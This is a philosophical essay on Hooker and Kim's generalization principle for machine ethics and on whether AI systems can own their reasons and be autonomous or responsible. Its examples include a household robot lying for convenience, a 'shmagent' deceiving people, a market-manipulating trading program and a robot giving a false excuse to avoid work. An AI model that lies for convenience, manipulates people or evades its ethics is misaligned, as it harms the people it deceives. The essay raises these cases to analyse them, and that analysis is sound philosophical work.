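The third premise rests on the universality of reason, the idea that a reason's validity should not depend on who has it. If a man thinks a sore throat is sufficient reason to miss choir practice, he has to accept that it is sufficient reason for any other singer in the same position. Hooker and Kim go further and hold that when he chooses an action for himself, he chooses it for everyone who has the same reasons.

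From this they derive the generalization principle, under which an agent must be able to believe rationally that its reasons are consistent with the assumption that everyone who has them acts the same way. The principle is closely related to Kant's categorical imperative, his supreme principle of morality. One version of the imperative is to act only on principles we could will as universal laws.

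The robot lied because lying was convenient. If everyone lied whenever it was convenient, nobody would believe such statements, and the neighbour would go and look in her shed, so the robot's reason would no longer justify the lie. According to Hooker and Kim, the robot is both adopting and not adopting a policy of lying for convenience, because adopting it for everyone would defeat its purpose. They claim only that the robot's reasons are inconsistent with everyone acting on them, not that other people will copy the robot.

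The principle allows some lies. Hooker and Kim describe how employees in an Amsterdam office building, to avoid tipping off the Nazi police, said they didn't know where Anne Frank and her family were, although the family was hiding in the building. If everyone with this reason lied, the police might stop believing such answers, but they still wouldn't find out where anyone was hiding. The lie would still achieve its purpose, so it passes the test. Hooker uses the same reasoning to answer a critic who thought Kantian ethics too risky to program into a machine because it would forbid lying even to protect a refugee.

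### The formal version

In their 2018 paper on rules for machines, Hooker and Kim express the principle in modal logic, which deals with possibility and necessity. They write an action plan as C(a) ⇒ A(a), with the reasons on the left and the act on the right. The plan is generalizable only if the following is true:

◇P( C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x( C(x) ⇒ A(x) ) )

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | The agent whose plan we are testing |
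| C(a) | All the conditions that make up the reasons are true of a |
| A(a) | a performs the act |
| ⇒ | The agent takes the conditions on the left as sufficient reason for the act on the right |
| ∧ | And |
| ∀x | For every agent x |
| P(...) | It is physically possible that ... |
| ◇ | The agent can rationally believe that ... |

In words, the agent can rationally believe that it could still have these reasons and perform the act in a world where everyone adopted the same plan. Hooker and Kim also write □S to mean that rationality requires the agent to believe S. They define ◇S as ¬□¬S, where ¬ means "not", so ◇S means that rationality doesn't require the agent to deny S.

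Their example is a shopper who steals a watch from an open display because he would like a new one and can get away with it. If everyone with these reasons stole, the shop would put its watches under glass and install a security system, and he could no longer get away with it. He can't rationally believe that his reasons would still hold if everyone acted on them, so the formula is false and the theft is unethical.

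Because of the diamond, the test depends on what the agent can rationally believe, even if that belief is false. A shopper with excellent but misleading evidence that shops never react to theft could pass it. Passing is also necessary but not sufficient for being ethical, so a plan that passes may still be wrong on other grounds.

### The ambulance

Hooker and Kim's self-driving ambulance shows how the test works and how a designer could evade it. Suppose a city's ambulances make 20 emergency trips and 60 non-emergency trips a day. One ambulance uses its siren on non-emergency trips and saves six minutes each time, because few others do so and drivers still pull over. Its plan is "if a patient needs non-emergency transport, and the siren would get them there sooner, use the siren". If every ambulance followed this plan, drivers would hear 80 sirens a day, 60 of them without an emergency.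 Suppose drivers then stopped yielding. The plan would fail the test because one of its reasons, that the siren would get the patient there sooner, would be false.

Suppose the designer replaces this plan with the long list of narrow rules, one for each route and hour of the day. Fifty locations give 50 × 49 = 2,450 routes, which makes 58,800 rules over 24 hours. With 60 trips a day, the average rule applies once every 980 days. Drivers wouldn't notice an extra siren every two or three years, so each siren would still save six minutes, and every rule would pass if tested alone. But together the rules would turn on the siren for every non-emergency trip.

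To close this loophole, Hooker and Kim require an action plan to be maximal, or as general as possible while still accurately describing the agent's reasoning. The maximal plan behind all 58,800 rules is the original one, which fails. In the 2018 paper, a human ambulance driver uses his siren because he is late for an appointment with his boss. If he would also use it when late to collect his children from day care, his real reason is that he needs to be on time. A tester can check this by changing the appointment and seeing whether he still uses the siren.

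The result depends heavily on the facts. If drivers yielded less readily but the siren still saved one minute, the plan would pass. But drivers would also yield less readily to real emergencies, and a patient with a heart attack might reach hospital five minutes later. That delay doesn't affect the result of the generalization test, because the ambulance's plan fails only if it would defeat its own purpose of getting its patient there sooner.

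Hooker and Kim have another principle for such cases. Among the acts that pass their other tests, an agent must choose one that it can rationally believe will produce the most utility, meaning happiness or whatever else it values for its own sake. Hooker derives this from the universality of reason too, arguing that if I value my happiness for its own sake, I have to value everyone's. This is doubtful. A mother can consistently think that every parent should put their own children first without being committed to caring about all children equally.

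### Respect for autonomy, consent and interference

The principle of respect for autonomy forbids an agent from choosing a plan if it is rationally required to believe that the plan will interfere with another agent's plan. Because plans are conditional, this allows some use of force. Suppose a woman decides to cross the street to a bus stop if no cars are coming. She steps out without noticing a car, and her robot pulls her back. The robot hasn't interfered with her plan, because she never planned to cross in front of a car. If the street had been clear, the same pull would have violated her autonomy.

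The principle of informed consent allows an agent to interfere with a person's plan if that person knowingly agreed to the possibility of interference and agreeing was itself a coherent plan. Hooker and Kim illustrate this with a nursing home robot that tells the staff when a patient refuses her medicine. She would rather keep her refusal secret, but Hooker and Kim say that a preference is not an action plan, so telling the staff doesn't violate her autonomy. If the staff would then confine her to the building when she had been planning to go out, the robot may tell them only if she agreed to the policy when she moved in. She must also have understood the policy and had a realistic alternative, so signing a stack of papers may not be enough.

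According to the interference principle, coercion that prevents only unethical behaviour doesn't violate anyone's autonomy. A robot may grab the arm of someone who is about to steal a phone, but it may not lock someone in a closet to stop him falsifying his tax return, because this would also prevent many ethical actions. Hooker allows more force where the other agent has implicitly consented. For example, you may tie up a burglar who is wrecking your house if you have to assume that he would do the same to you for wrecking his.

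In each case, much depends on how we write the if-part of the plan. McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, describes two guests at a party who both want the last slice of brie. The guest who reaches the table first takes the slice and ruins the other's plan, but does nothing wrong, so McDonald concludes that the autonomy principle is too restrictive. Hooker and Kim could reply that the slower guest's plan was really "if there is any brie left, take it", and that nobody interfered with that plan. But a pickpocket could say the same about a woman who planned to buy lunch, since her plan was presumably "if I have my wallet, buy lunch", and she no longer has her wallet.

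The argument for the autonomy principle also has a gap. Someone who overrides another agent's plan supposedly endorses the same treatment of herself. But she can accept that other people have good reasons without deciding that they should succeed. Two applicants for the same job can each accept that the other has an equally good reason to apply and still intend to get the job.

### Does a plan that fails the test contradict itself?

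The robot could assume that most people tell the truth, so lying about the ladder was an effective way to save itself a walk. The generalization test shows that the lie would be useless if everybody lied for convenience. That is a contradiction only if the robot, by lying, has chosen a world where everybody does so, and the universality of reason doesn't establish that it has. Universality requires the robot to accept that anyone in its position would be justified in lying, but its position includes having neighbours who believe what they hear.

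Some innocent plans fail the test in the same way. Suppose a man swims at seven in the morning because the pool is empty then. If everyone who wanted an empty pool came at seven, it would be full. Yet he has done nothing wrong, and his reason explains why he swims at that hour. Hooker and Kim could say that his true plan is to swim whenever the pool is empty, which passes the test because people could spread themselves over the day. But then the ambulance could adopt the plan of using its siren whenever drivers will still pull over for it. That plan would pass too, because if every ambulance followed it, they would use their sirens less once drivers began to ignore them, and some of the unnecessary sirens would still save time.

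Hooker and Kim also use "coherent" in two senses. The second premise is plausible if coherent reasons are reasons that make sense of the act. If the robot had said that it lied because Tuesday is heavier than the moon, we would have no explanation of the lie. But Hooker and Kim don't require the reasons to be good, so "Lying was easier than carrying the ladder" is coherent in this sense. Greed and jealousy can likewise explain a crime even though they don't generalise. The third premise, however, needs coherent reasons to be reasons on which everyone could act at once. No single meaning makes both premises true, so the argument fails.

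The generalization test also passes some plans that it should reject. Suppose a murderer is hiding in his friend's attic, and the friend tells the police that she doesn't know where he is. She lies to withhold information from the police, and she would still succeed if everyone with this reason lied. Her lie therefore passes the test for the same reason as the lie about Anne Frank. One lie is admirable and the other shameful because of who was hiding and what the police would do to them, but the test includes neither factor.

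McDonald also uses Kant's example of a plan to ignore people in need. We can conceive of a world in which everyone is selfish, so the plan doesn't defeat itself. Kant objected that we could not rationally *will* such a world, since we may need help ourselves. Philosophers distinguish an inconsistency in what we can will from one in what we can conceive, and McDonald points out that Hooker and Kim's formula tests only for the second. They could use their utilitarian principle to condemn both the selfish plan and the murderer's friend, but that would depend on whether they can justify the principle.

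### Who decides what the reason is?

The 2018 paper concedes that humans have to identify the maximal action plans before anyone can test them. This is often possible, as with the late ambulance driver, but the rule can produce strange results when somebody's reasons really are narrow. Suppose a driver would use his siren only when he is late for his boss, because she has a terrible temper. This narrow plan is his true one. Few drivers are ever in this situation, so even if all of them did the same, other drivers would still yield to sirens and the city would have no reason to crack down. His plan therefore passes, while the plan of a driver who uses the siren whenever he is in a hurry fails, even though both drivers may have done the same thing.

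Neural networks make it even harder to identify the plan. Hooker and Kim consider the rule "if a network of a certain kind, trained in a certain way, says to use the siren, use it". To test this rule, the designer has to work out what would happen if all ambulances followed the network's output, which is difficult when nobody understands the network. The rule also leaves out why the network recommends a siren. If it recommends one because a patient has expensive insurance, the designer needs to test that reason. The tester's method of changing one fact at a time can help identify such reasons.

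### Who does wrong?

If wrongdoing is never action, it is hard to say who does wrong. A man might spend three years planning a fraud, forging documents and rehearsing his answers to the auditors. On Hooker and Kim's view, his fraud is no more an action than a hiccup is. Henry Sidgwick pressed this objection against Kant in 1888. If the law of a free will is the principle of morality, it seems that nobody freely does wrong.

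Hooker and Kim's method makes the problem worse. To show that the theft of the watch is unethical, they first have to identify the conditions that the thief considered sufficient reason to steal. They can't apply the test until they have explained the theft by his reasons, so the test can hardly show that no such explanation exists. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, say that an unethical action plan is "strictly speaking, not an action plan", yet they have to treat it as one to evaluate it.

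A less drastic answer is that wrongdoing is defective action. Korsgaard (1999), in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, argued that we make ourselves into unified agents by deliberating and acting, and that an action is good when we choose it in a way that unifies us. She developed this view in her book *Self-Constitution* (2009), where she compares an agent to a house. A house needs walls and a roof, but a shabby one that lets in the rain is still a house. Similarly, someone who acts badly unifies himself poorly, but he still acts, because unity comes in degrees.

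Korsgaard tries to connect unity with morality by arguing that nobody can will an action for one case alone. If a woman takes an umbrella because it is raining, she must regard rain as a reason to take one on similar days. Otherwise she is only acting on impulse. *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* (2011), a critical notice of the book, raises doubts about this argument. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that agents act on general principles, and a thief can also act on a general principle.

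Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, objects that people who do evil often plan it carefully and may be thoroughly unified. Pauer-Studer also challenges Korsgaard's suggestion that a wrongdoer has adopted the wrong law. Korsgaard borrows from Plato the idea that honour, prudence, wantonness or obsession can govern a person as they can govern a city. But she justifies morality by arguing that the categorical imperative is the law of every autonomous will, so an autonomous person would have no other law to adopt. Rose-Barry (2017), in *Defective Actions and Tyrannical Souls*, also argues that Korsgaard's account fails to explain evil.

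Hooker and Kim could follow Korsgaard and say that the fraudster acts defectively. This would be easier to believe, but it would weaken their conclusion. They could no longer claim that an autonomous machine is ethical, only that an unethical one is less than perfectly autonomous, and such a machine could still commit fraud.

Pauer-Studer's own solution separates agency from morality by distinguishing the rules that make up a practice from the rules that guide people within it. A chess player who once moves a pawn sideways has broken a rule but is still playing chess, whereas someone who rejects the rules altogether has stopped playing. Similarly, an agent can do wrong and still be a moral agent. If he rejects morality altogether, he may lose his identity as a moral agent, but he is still an agent. This view is the most useful for judging machines because it lets us say that a system acts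 for reasons before we know whether it recognises any moral ones.

Hooker instead gives up the idea of responsibility. He argues that many criminals grew up with gangs or abuse, and we can't say how far they are responsible for what they do. He thinks that we really need to encourage ethical behaviour when we want to hold people responsible, and that incentives can do this only because behaviour has causes. When a robot goes wrong, it may help to make its designers liable even if they took every precaution, as American law already does with manufacturers of defective products. The designers would then build the cost of failures into the price.

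This is sensible advice about what to do after a robot has misbehaved, but it doesn't tell us who did wrong. Hooker describes the demands of ethics as a call to exercise our capacity for autonomous action, so he could say that a wrongdoer is an agent who fails to exercise it. But someone who hiccups also fails to exercise it, and hiccuping isn't wrong. The fraudster, unlike the person with hiccups, could have exercised his capacity. Hooker can't easily rely on this difference, because he has given up the notion of responsibility that involves being able to do otherwise.

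### Why be an agent?

Even if all action had to be ethical, we could ask why anyone should care about acting. Enoch raised this problem in *Agency, shmagency* (2006) for constitutivism, the view that the norms we ought to follow come from the nature of action. He imagined a "shmagent", which is almost like an agent but lacks whatever aim or standard is essential to agency. If we tell a shmagent that it isn't acting, it can reply that it is happy shmacting. In *Shmagency Revisited*, Enoch explains that norms essential to agency may be as arbitrary as the desires we happen to have, unless we have some independent reason to be agents.

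One reply is that people can't help being agents, since anybody who asks whether to be one is already deliberating and so is already an agent. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that philosophers have overestimated the objection because both sides have misunderstood where the norms of agency get their authority. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues that we don't need a reason to be agents, since the nature of agency can give agents reasons even if they had no reason to become agents. Similarly, a father seems to have reasons to feed his baby whether or not he had any reason to have one.

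These replies may work for people, but they don't help Hooker and Kim reassure anyone about machines, because an engineer really can choose whether to build an agent or a shmagent. The shmagent could plan, weigh considerations, change its behaviour when they change and report them accurately, without ever checking whether its plans generalise. Hooker and Kim would say that it isn't truly autonomous, but that wouldn't protect anybody, because it could still deceive people as effectively as any agent.

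Hooker says that an ethical machine will not reprogram itself to avoid ethics, because that would be unethical. This is true of a machine that is already ethical, but we still need to know how to build and recognise one. He also accepts that some autonomous machines, like some children, will turn out to be "clever scoundrels" and that we need safeguards against them, although by his own definition a scoundrel's misdeeds are not autonomous actions.

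### Combining principles with facts

After discussing what autonomous machines would be like, Kim and colleagues consider how to make present machines follow ethical rules. They warn against learning the rules from human behaviour, since the fact that people do something doesn't show that they ought to. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from Twitter users, soon produced racist and misogynistic messages after some people sent it similar ones. Kim and colleagues also don't want to rely on the intuitions of professional ethicists, because research has found that experts share many of other people's biases.

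Their hybrid proposal uses ethical principles to determine what would have to be true for a plan to be ethical, and observation to determine whether it is true. In the ambulance case, the generalization principle yields the test proposition that it is rational to believe sirens would still save time if every ambulance used them on every trip. A machine-learning system could then gather evidence about how drivers would react. In the stolen watch case, researchers could ask shop owners what they would do if theft became widespread.

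People's opinions matter here only as facts about the world. In some countries, drivers may pull out of a side street without waiting for a gap, because others expect it and make room. Elsewhere, this would cause accidents. A self-driving car therefore needs to know what local drivers expect, but their expectations affect only how dangerous the manoeuvre is. The utilitarian principle then determines whether the car should pull out. This is a good way to keep moral principles apart from evidence. Kim and colleagues say they don't defend the principles in this paper, so the strength of the hybrid depends on arguments for them made elsewhere.

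An example from Kim and colleagues shows how badly the formal details can go wrong. A pedestrian runs in front of a car while another driver follows close behind. Braking passes the autonomy test because the driver behind might stop in time, "even if this is improbable". Not braking fails because the pedestrian would certainly be killed or badly hurt. Only braking passes, so they see no need to check the other principles. By this reasoning, the car would have to brake even if braking had a 95 per cent chance of killing a family of five in the car behind. The utilitarian principle could account for this probability, but it applies only to acts that have passed the other tests.

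McDonald doubted in 2022 that machines could judge what it is rational to believe or imagine a world in which everyone acts on the same plan. This criticism is much weaker now, because current language models can describe what drivers would do if ambulances abused their sirens. His other criticism doesn't depend on the state of technology. Kant's formula of humanity forbids us to treat a person merely as a means, and McDonald argues that applying it takes ethical insight. We have to recognise who counts as a person, which philosophers dispute, and distinguish using someone as a means from using them merely as a means. A passenger uses a taxi driver as a means of getting home, which is fine, but she would be using him merely as a means if she never intended to pay. McDonald doubts that a network that supplies only descriptive facts could draw such distinctions.

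McDonald supports this with two imaginary contracts. In one, people who buy a self-driving car agree that it will lock them in unless they are about to do whatever most benefits the greatest number of people. In the other, everyone in a society agrees that a car may swerve into a pedestrian to save a larger number of passengers. Both contracts maximise utility, everyone has consented, and we can conceive of everyone signing them. He says they pass all the tests and are still wrong, because they treat people merely as means.

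The locked car is the better example, since hardly anyone would think an old signature justifies keeping a passenger prisoner. The swerving car is less clear. If everyone is equally likely to be the passenger or the pedestrian, the agreement lowers everyone's risk of being killed, and some people would consider it fair. Kim and colleagues could dismiss both examples as appeals to intuition, which they distrust. But then only the derivation could show that their principles are correct, and it has the gaps described above. McDonald's objection also applies to people, who often disagree about when someone is merely being used. It shows that the tests are incomplete, whether a human or a machine applies them.

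### What remains without the ethical conclusion

Hooker and Kim's criterion of agency doesn't depend on their ethics. They first define an action as behaviour that reasons can explain, and only then argue that unethical reasons explain nothing. We can reject that argument and keep the definition, as long as a coherent reason only has to make sense of the act. The robot's lie about the ladder would then count as an action, even though it was wrong.

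In this sense, coherence is still worth checking. Suppose the household robot refuses to wash the dishes because of its rusty joints, then spends the afternoon standing in the garden pond. Its owner should ask why water matters in the kitchen but not in the pond. If it answers that a child had fallen in, its reasons are coherent, because that is a relevant difference. If it can't give one, she should doubt that rust explains its refusal. The universality of reason still holds in the modest sense that an agent that treats a fact as a reason in one case should treat it as a reason in similar cases, or be able to say what makes them different.

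A system can act for reasons and still behave unethically, so establishing that it is an agent is no evidence that we can trust it. A trading program that manipulates a market because doing so is profitable may be as much an agent as one that refuses to, and its misconduct is no evidence that it is only a mechanism.

Rejecting the ethical conclusion also makes it harder for owners of autonomous machines to justify stopping them. Hooker and Kim could say that stopping a theft never violates the thief's autonomy, because stealing isn't an exercise of agency. But if stealing is an action, an owner who stops her robot from stealing overrides a choice it made for reasons. She needs another justification, such as protecting the person it was about to rob.

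## Are the reasons the system's own?

Suppose the household robot's maker programmed it to care about clean dishes and its joints, and to put the joints first. The robot stays away from the sink for coherent reasons and reports them accurately. Someone could still object that these reasons are the maker's. Ownership is the condition that the mechanism or reasons behind an act belong to the agent and were not merely put there by someone else.

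Kantians object that an autonomous being gives the law to itself, whereas a programmed being obeys a law that others gave it. In debates about free will, philosophers raise the same objection by comparing designed agents with manipulated ones. If a scientist secretly rewired a woman's brain to give her new values, we would hesitate to blame her for acting on them. A designer seems to give a machine its values in the same way, only earlier.

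The objection casts doubt on a machine's autonomy and moral responsibility, which require more than agency does, but neither form of it shows that the machine isn't an agent. The woman with the rewired brain still weighs considerations and acts on them, so she acts for reasons, whoever gave them to her.

### A law given by others

Kant called a will heteronomous if it takes its law from outside itself. In *Autonomous Reboot*, White applies this to the "moral governor", the roboticist Ronald Arkin's name for software that keeps a military robot within pre-programmed rules. White thinks the phrase is contradictory in Kantian ethics, because a robot under such a governor does not govern itself.

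We should distinguish how an agent got a rule from why it follows the rule now. Other people taught nearly all of us to keep promises. On Kant's account, an adult can still be autonomous in keeping them if she does so because she sees the reason for it and not because her parents told her to. Suppose the robot's maker gave it a rule against washing up after ten at night, so it wouldn't wake anyone. One evening the whole family is away. If the robot understands the reason for the rule, it will notice that there is nobody to wake and perhaps ask whether it may go ahead. It may still decide to obey, much as a new employee follows a policy she disagrees with. But if the only reason it can give for obeying is that the rule is in its program, it isn't governing itself in this matter.

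In 2009 Ryan Tonkens presented a dilemma for anyone trying to build a Kantian moral machine. If the attempt fails, the machine will always need human direction. If it succeeds, the makers will have violated Kant's standards by creating a rational being merely as a means to their ends. They would also owe it the respect, rights and status of a human being, which Tonkens assumed machine ethicists did not want to grant. He added that a Kantian agent must be free to act wrongly, whereas machine ethicists wanted machines that never do.

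White agrees with much of this but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that Kantian ethics requires us to create fully autonomous machines and that we must admit the right kinds of machine to the moral community. The second claim is easier to defend. If a machine can set its own ends, it has what Kant thought deserves respect, and its makers' reluctance is not a reason to deny it that respect. A duty to create such machines is harder to establish, because we do not wrong a machine by never building it.

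Tonkens's charge against the makers also depends on the word "merely". A couple may have a child partly because they want someone to take over the farm, but they don't treat him merely as a means if they let him become a dentist. A company that would scrap its robot for refusing to work has a weaker defence. The dilemma concerns whether we should make autonomous machines. It doesn't help us recognise one, because a child whose parents had him for a bad reason can still grow up to be autonomous.

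### Taking responsibility for a mechanism

Fischer and Ravizza require ownership because hypnosis or brainwashing could give somebody a mechanism that responds to reasons perfectly well. On their account, a person makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it, which has three parts:

1. She sees herself as an agent whose choices affect the world.
2. She accepts that other people may fairly praise, blame or resent her for how she uses the mechanism.
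3. She bases both of these beliefs on her evidence in an appropriate way.

Children usually get this evidence from the people who raise them. A girl's parents scold her for hitting her brother and thank her for laying the table, and she learns that both were her doing. She takes responsibility for a kind of mechanism, such as ordinary deliberation, so she doesn't have to do it again for each decision. If a neuroscientist later steers her with electrodes, he uses a mechanism she has never taken responsibility for. Under the third part, he can't get around this by implanting the belief that she is responsible.

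A language model easily produces the words "That was my mistake, and I take responsibility", but it may have been trained to apologise whatever happened. In Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread", planting the concept in a model was enough to make it claim as its own a word it hadn't chosen. A tester could show a hotel-booking agent some of its own bad bookings mixed with another system's, along with the records needed to tell them apart. If the agent apologises for all of them, its apologies are not evidence of ownership.

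This account makes ownership depend too much on what agents believe about themselves. A philosopher who sincerely believes that nobody is ever responsible for anything doesn't accept that others may fairly blame her, so the account implies that she would not be responsible for stealing a colleague's book. A developer could also train a model to deny that it is an agent, and the denial would be weak evidence that it wasn't one. It is better to treat taking responsibility as evidence of ownership than as a requirement for it.

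### Manipulated people and designed people

Alfred Mele gave a well-known example of manipulation. Ann is a hard-working philosopher who loves her work. Her colleague Beth has many other interests, which annoys the dean, so he has a team of scientists secretly give her Ann's values. Beth now works as hard as Ann and wholeheartedly approves of her new life. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, although their minds are now alike in every relevant way. If he is right, autonomy depends partly on an agent's history.

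A newly built machine differs from Beth because it had no earlier values for anyone to override. Mele's zygote case is closer. In a deterministic universe, Diana knows the state of everything and all the laws of nature. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years, so she assembles a zygote, atom by atom, that will grow into a man called Ernie. Thirty years later, Ernie deliberates rationally, decides that a certain act is best and does it, which brings about the event. The argument runs as follows:

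1. Because of how Diana made him, Ernie is neither free nor responsible.
2. There is no relevant difference between the way Ernie came to exist and the way anyone else does in a deterministic universe.
3. Therefore, nobody in a deterministic universe is free or responsible.

Derk Pereboom reaches the same conclusion through a series of four cases. In each, a man called Plum kills a woman called White for selfish reasons. Plum responds to reasons, approves of his own desires and doesn't act on an irresistible urge.

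1. Neuroscientists control Plum's brain directly and make him reason selfishly when he decides to kill.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly in many situations, including this one.
3. Plum's family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
4. Plum is an ordinary person in a deterministic world, and his genes and circumstances made him reason this way.

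Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum isn't responsible in the first case. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next could make Plum responsible, so Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either. For example, it seems irrelevant whether the programming took place a few seconds or forty years before the murder.

In McKenna's terms, someone who takes the soft line holds that the manipulated agent isn't responsible but differs from the rest of us, while someone who takes the hard line holds that he is responsible. Harry Frankfurt took the hard line and saw no paradox in a manipulator creating a morally free agent. Fischer takes the soft line on Pereboom's first case, because the mechanism that leads to the murder isn't Plum's own, but the hard line on the second case and on Ernie. In the second case, the neuroscientists gave Plum his way of reasoning, but it is still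 his because there was no earlier Plum whose reasoning they bypassed.

Fischer's position works well for machines. The values the maker first gave the household robot are like Ernie's zygote, since the robot had to start with some values. But if the maker installs an overnight update five years later that makes the robot sincerely prefer the maker's own brand of detergent, the robot is now like Beth. Someone judging a machine should therefore ask whether anybody has changed its values since it began to act and, if so, whether they gave it reasons for the change or altered the values directly.

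### Designers, genes and upbringing

Hooker replies to the objection that nature and society shape us in the same way. Nobody chooses their genes, their parents or their first language. If reasons that come from outside can't be our own, no human has reasons of their own. This answers the simplest form of the objection, but a designer may still differ from nature and society in a relevant way.

The designer's intention may matter. Robyn Repko Waller argues that an agent deserves less praise or blame for an act if someone else intended him to perform it and brought it about. Fischer objects that Diana could have put the same atoms together by accident. Ernie would then live exactly the same life, and it's hard to see why his responsibility should depend on what she intended before he was born.

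Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias look for the causal source of an action, roughly the factor that most reliably makes the difference to whether it happens. If you travel home, the source is normally your decision, because in most circumstances you would have stayed if you had decided to. But if a kidnapper was determined to take you home whatever you decided, the source is the kidnapper's plan.

Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, adopts this idea but holds that a source undermines autonomy only if it is another agent's action. He concludes that no artificial system yet built is autonomous, because designers' actions are the source of most of what such systems do. Even a designer who tried to build an autonomous machine would probably fail, because choosing its parts would limit what it could do. Gudmunsen thinks a system that evolved might be autonomous, because the source of its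 behaviour could be natural selection, as it partly is for humans.

Designers are probably not the source of everything a modern system does. Suppose a hotel-booking agent picks a guest house in Leeds because it has a ground-floor room and the guest has a bad knee. The designers had no view about Leeds or knees. The agent would have chosen differently if it had weighed the facts differently, but probably not if the designers had been thinking about something else that day. Gudmunsen could reply that designers adapt a system to its purpose, just as someone designing a golf ball for the Moon would make it heavier. That makes them the source of the agent's general tendency to book suitable hotels, but not obviously of each choice.

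A tendency also isn't the system's own just because no designer influenced it. Cheung and colleagues found that language models lean towards answering "no", and as far as we know, nobody intended this. But the models have no reason for this bias, so it isn't self-government.

Gudmunsen's restriction to agents also has a strange consequence. Mele imagines that Beth acquires Ann's values by passing through an electrical field that nobody set up. Gudmunsen accepts that she would then meet his condition for autonomy, even though she has lost her old values just as completely as when the dean was responsible. Likewise, a robot could own values it got from a lightning strike, even though an identical robot from a factory could not own its values.

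A more important difference is that a designer can stay in control. Genes can't reverse a conclusion that somebody reaches, and parents who try to usually lose much of their control when their children leave home. A developer can restore an earlier version of a system every time it questions a certain value, or build it so that no argument will ever affect that value. Gudmunsen discusses a proposal to create artificial people who find their deepest fulfilment in serving humans. The philosopher Bartek Chomanski argues that making them would be manipulative, because even if they could reflect on their desires, they would find it nearly impossible to choose another life. A pianist's daughter, by contrast, may grow up to become a plumber. We should therefore ask whether a system can revise its original values when it meets good reasons to, and whether anybody is stopping it.

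### Design as hidden manipulation

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, argues that machines aren't responsible because their designers fix the beliefs and desires on which they act. Like Fischer, he accepts that someone can be responsible for an act even if a hidden intervention would have stopped them from choosing differently. But he thinks you aren't responsible for harming a woman if her enemy has manipulated your mind so that you can't even conceive of sparing her, and that design affects machines in the same way.

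He considers two ways a machine might escape its designers' influence. It could make some choices at random, but its designers decided that it would do so and which options were available, whereas a person who rolls a die has chosen to rely on it. It could also rewrite its own program, but it would judge each change by standards that came from the original design. This second argument would also count against human autonomy, because a woman who rejects her strict upbringing has to start from standards she already has, and many of them came from that upbringing.

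Courtenage makes an exception for companies. People design companies too, but a company's members bring beliefs and desires that its founders did not give them, so the manipulation is only partial and doesn't excuse the company. The manipulation of a language model may also be only partial. The model learns from text by millions of people, most of whom were not trying to shape it. Its developers select the text and train the model further, but founders also select and train their staff.

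Courtenage also allows that a sufficiently general design might leave a machine free enough to be responsible. His example is a robot whose goal is to make humans happy by being happy itself, and that must learn from people how to do this. He does not say how general the design must be. A chatbot whose developers want it to be helpful, honest and harmless seems closer to this robot than to his contrasting example, a face-recognition system that can only sort faces by whether the person may be lying. His exception might therefore cover some of the systems that people now most want to judge, unless their developers also train them in detail on how to pursue these broad goals.

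### Borrowed moral judgement

A machine may also take its reasons from people one decision at a time. Gudmunsen imagines a Moral Decision Machine with a huge database of situations in which humans made moral decisions. When it faces a new situation, it finds a relevantly identical one in the database and does what the human did. In a hostage negotiation, it might copy a cautious negotiator at first and a reckless one after the situation changes.

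Gudmunsen thinks this machine responds adequately to moral reasons, since it responds to the same facts as the humans it copies. But he denies that it is a moral agent, because it relies entirely on moral deference, which means accepting someone else's moral judgement as settling the matter. In an example he takes from the philosopher Alison Hills, Eleanor enjoys eating meat, but a trustworthy friend tells her that it is wrong, and she believes it without thinking further. Many philosophers find something amiss here, though they disagree about what. Hills thinks that Eleanor lacks moral understanding, while others think that her new belief doesn't express her own character. Gudmunsen relies on the second explanation, because he thinks the machine's decisions are as good as those of the humans it copies but don't come from any values of its own.

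He is probably too generous to the machine. He admits that it may be unable to identify or understand the reasons behind what it does. On the definition used so far, reasons-responsiveness includes recognising reasons, and a system can find a matching case without recognising what matters in it. Eleanor's difficulty suggests a way to test this. If she doesn't understand why eating meat is wrong, she may fail to conclude that eating chicken is wrong. A tester could give a system a moral judgement and the reason for it, then present some cases where only the reason applies and others where only the wording does.

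Gudmunsen suggests that systems trained on human feedback may also be deferring, as may those trained on human writing, although he calls the latter a borderline case. But learning from others need not mean always deferring to them. A medical student begins by copying her teachers, but stops deferring once she can explain why a treatment works and notice when it wouldn't. A language model that can apply a principle to a new case, and criticise the people it learned from, also does more than the Moral Decision Machine.

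### Representing an act as one's own

One of the two standard conditions for moral responsibility, the control condition, requires an agent to respond to reasons. In *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021) see nothing to prevent a machine from doing so, and they look for the real obstacle elsewhere. We detect that a swimmer needs help by noticing shouts and waving arms, which a machine can also detect. They reply to the designer objection that some machines, such as those produced by evolutionary algorithms, already have a modest independence from their designers, and that humans may not be the ultimate source of their own actions either.

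The epistemic condition requires the agent to be aware of what it is doing, whether that is right or wrong, what the consequences will be and what else it could do. The authors think a machine can represent the last three, but that the first is difficult. An agent has to be aware of the act as something that *it* is doing. Philosophers call this a *de se* representation, from the Latin for "about oneself".

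In one example, a substance changes the colour of people's noses if they have COVID-19. Marta looks in the mirror, but because of the light she doesn't see that her nose has changed colour, so she sets off for the cinema. A neighbour shouts, "Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19." If Marta doesn't realise that the neighbour means her, she can believe the neighbour and still not know that she herself is doing something wrong. In another example, two robots, C3PO and R2D2, know every fact about the room they are in, including that one of them is talking and the other is beeping. It seems that neither robot could work out from these facts alone which one it is.

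Adding the word "I" to a machine's vocabulary doesn't solve the problem, since the machine could use it as just another name. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller conclude that we can't say whether machines could be responsible until we have a good theory of *de se* representation. Some theories explain this kind of representation in terms of consciousness, and others in terms of the way living things maintain themselves.

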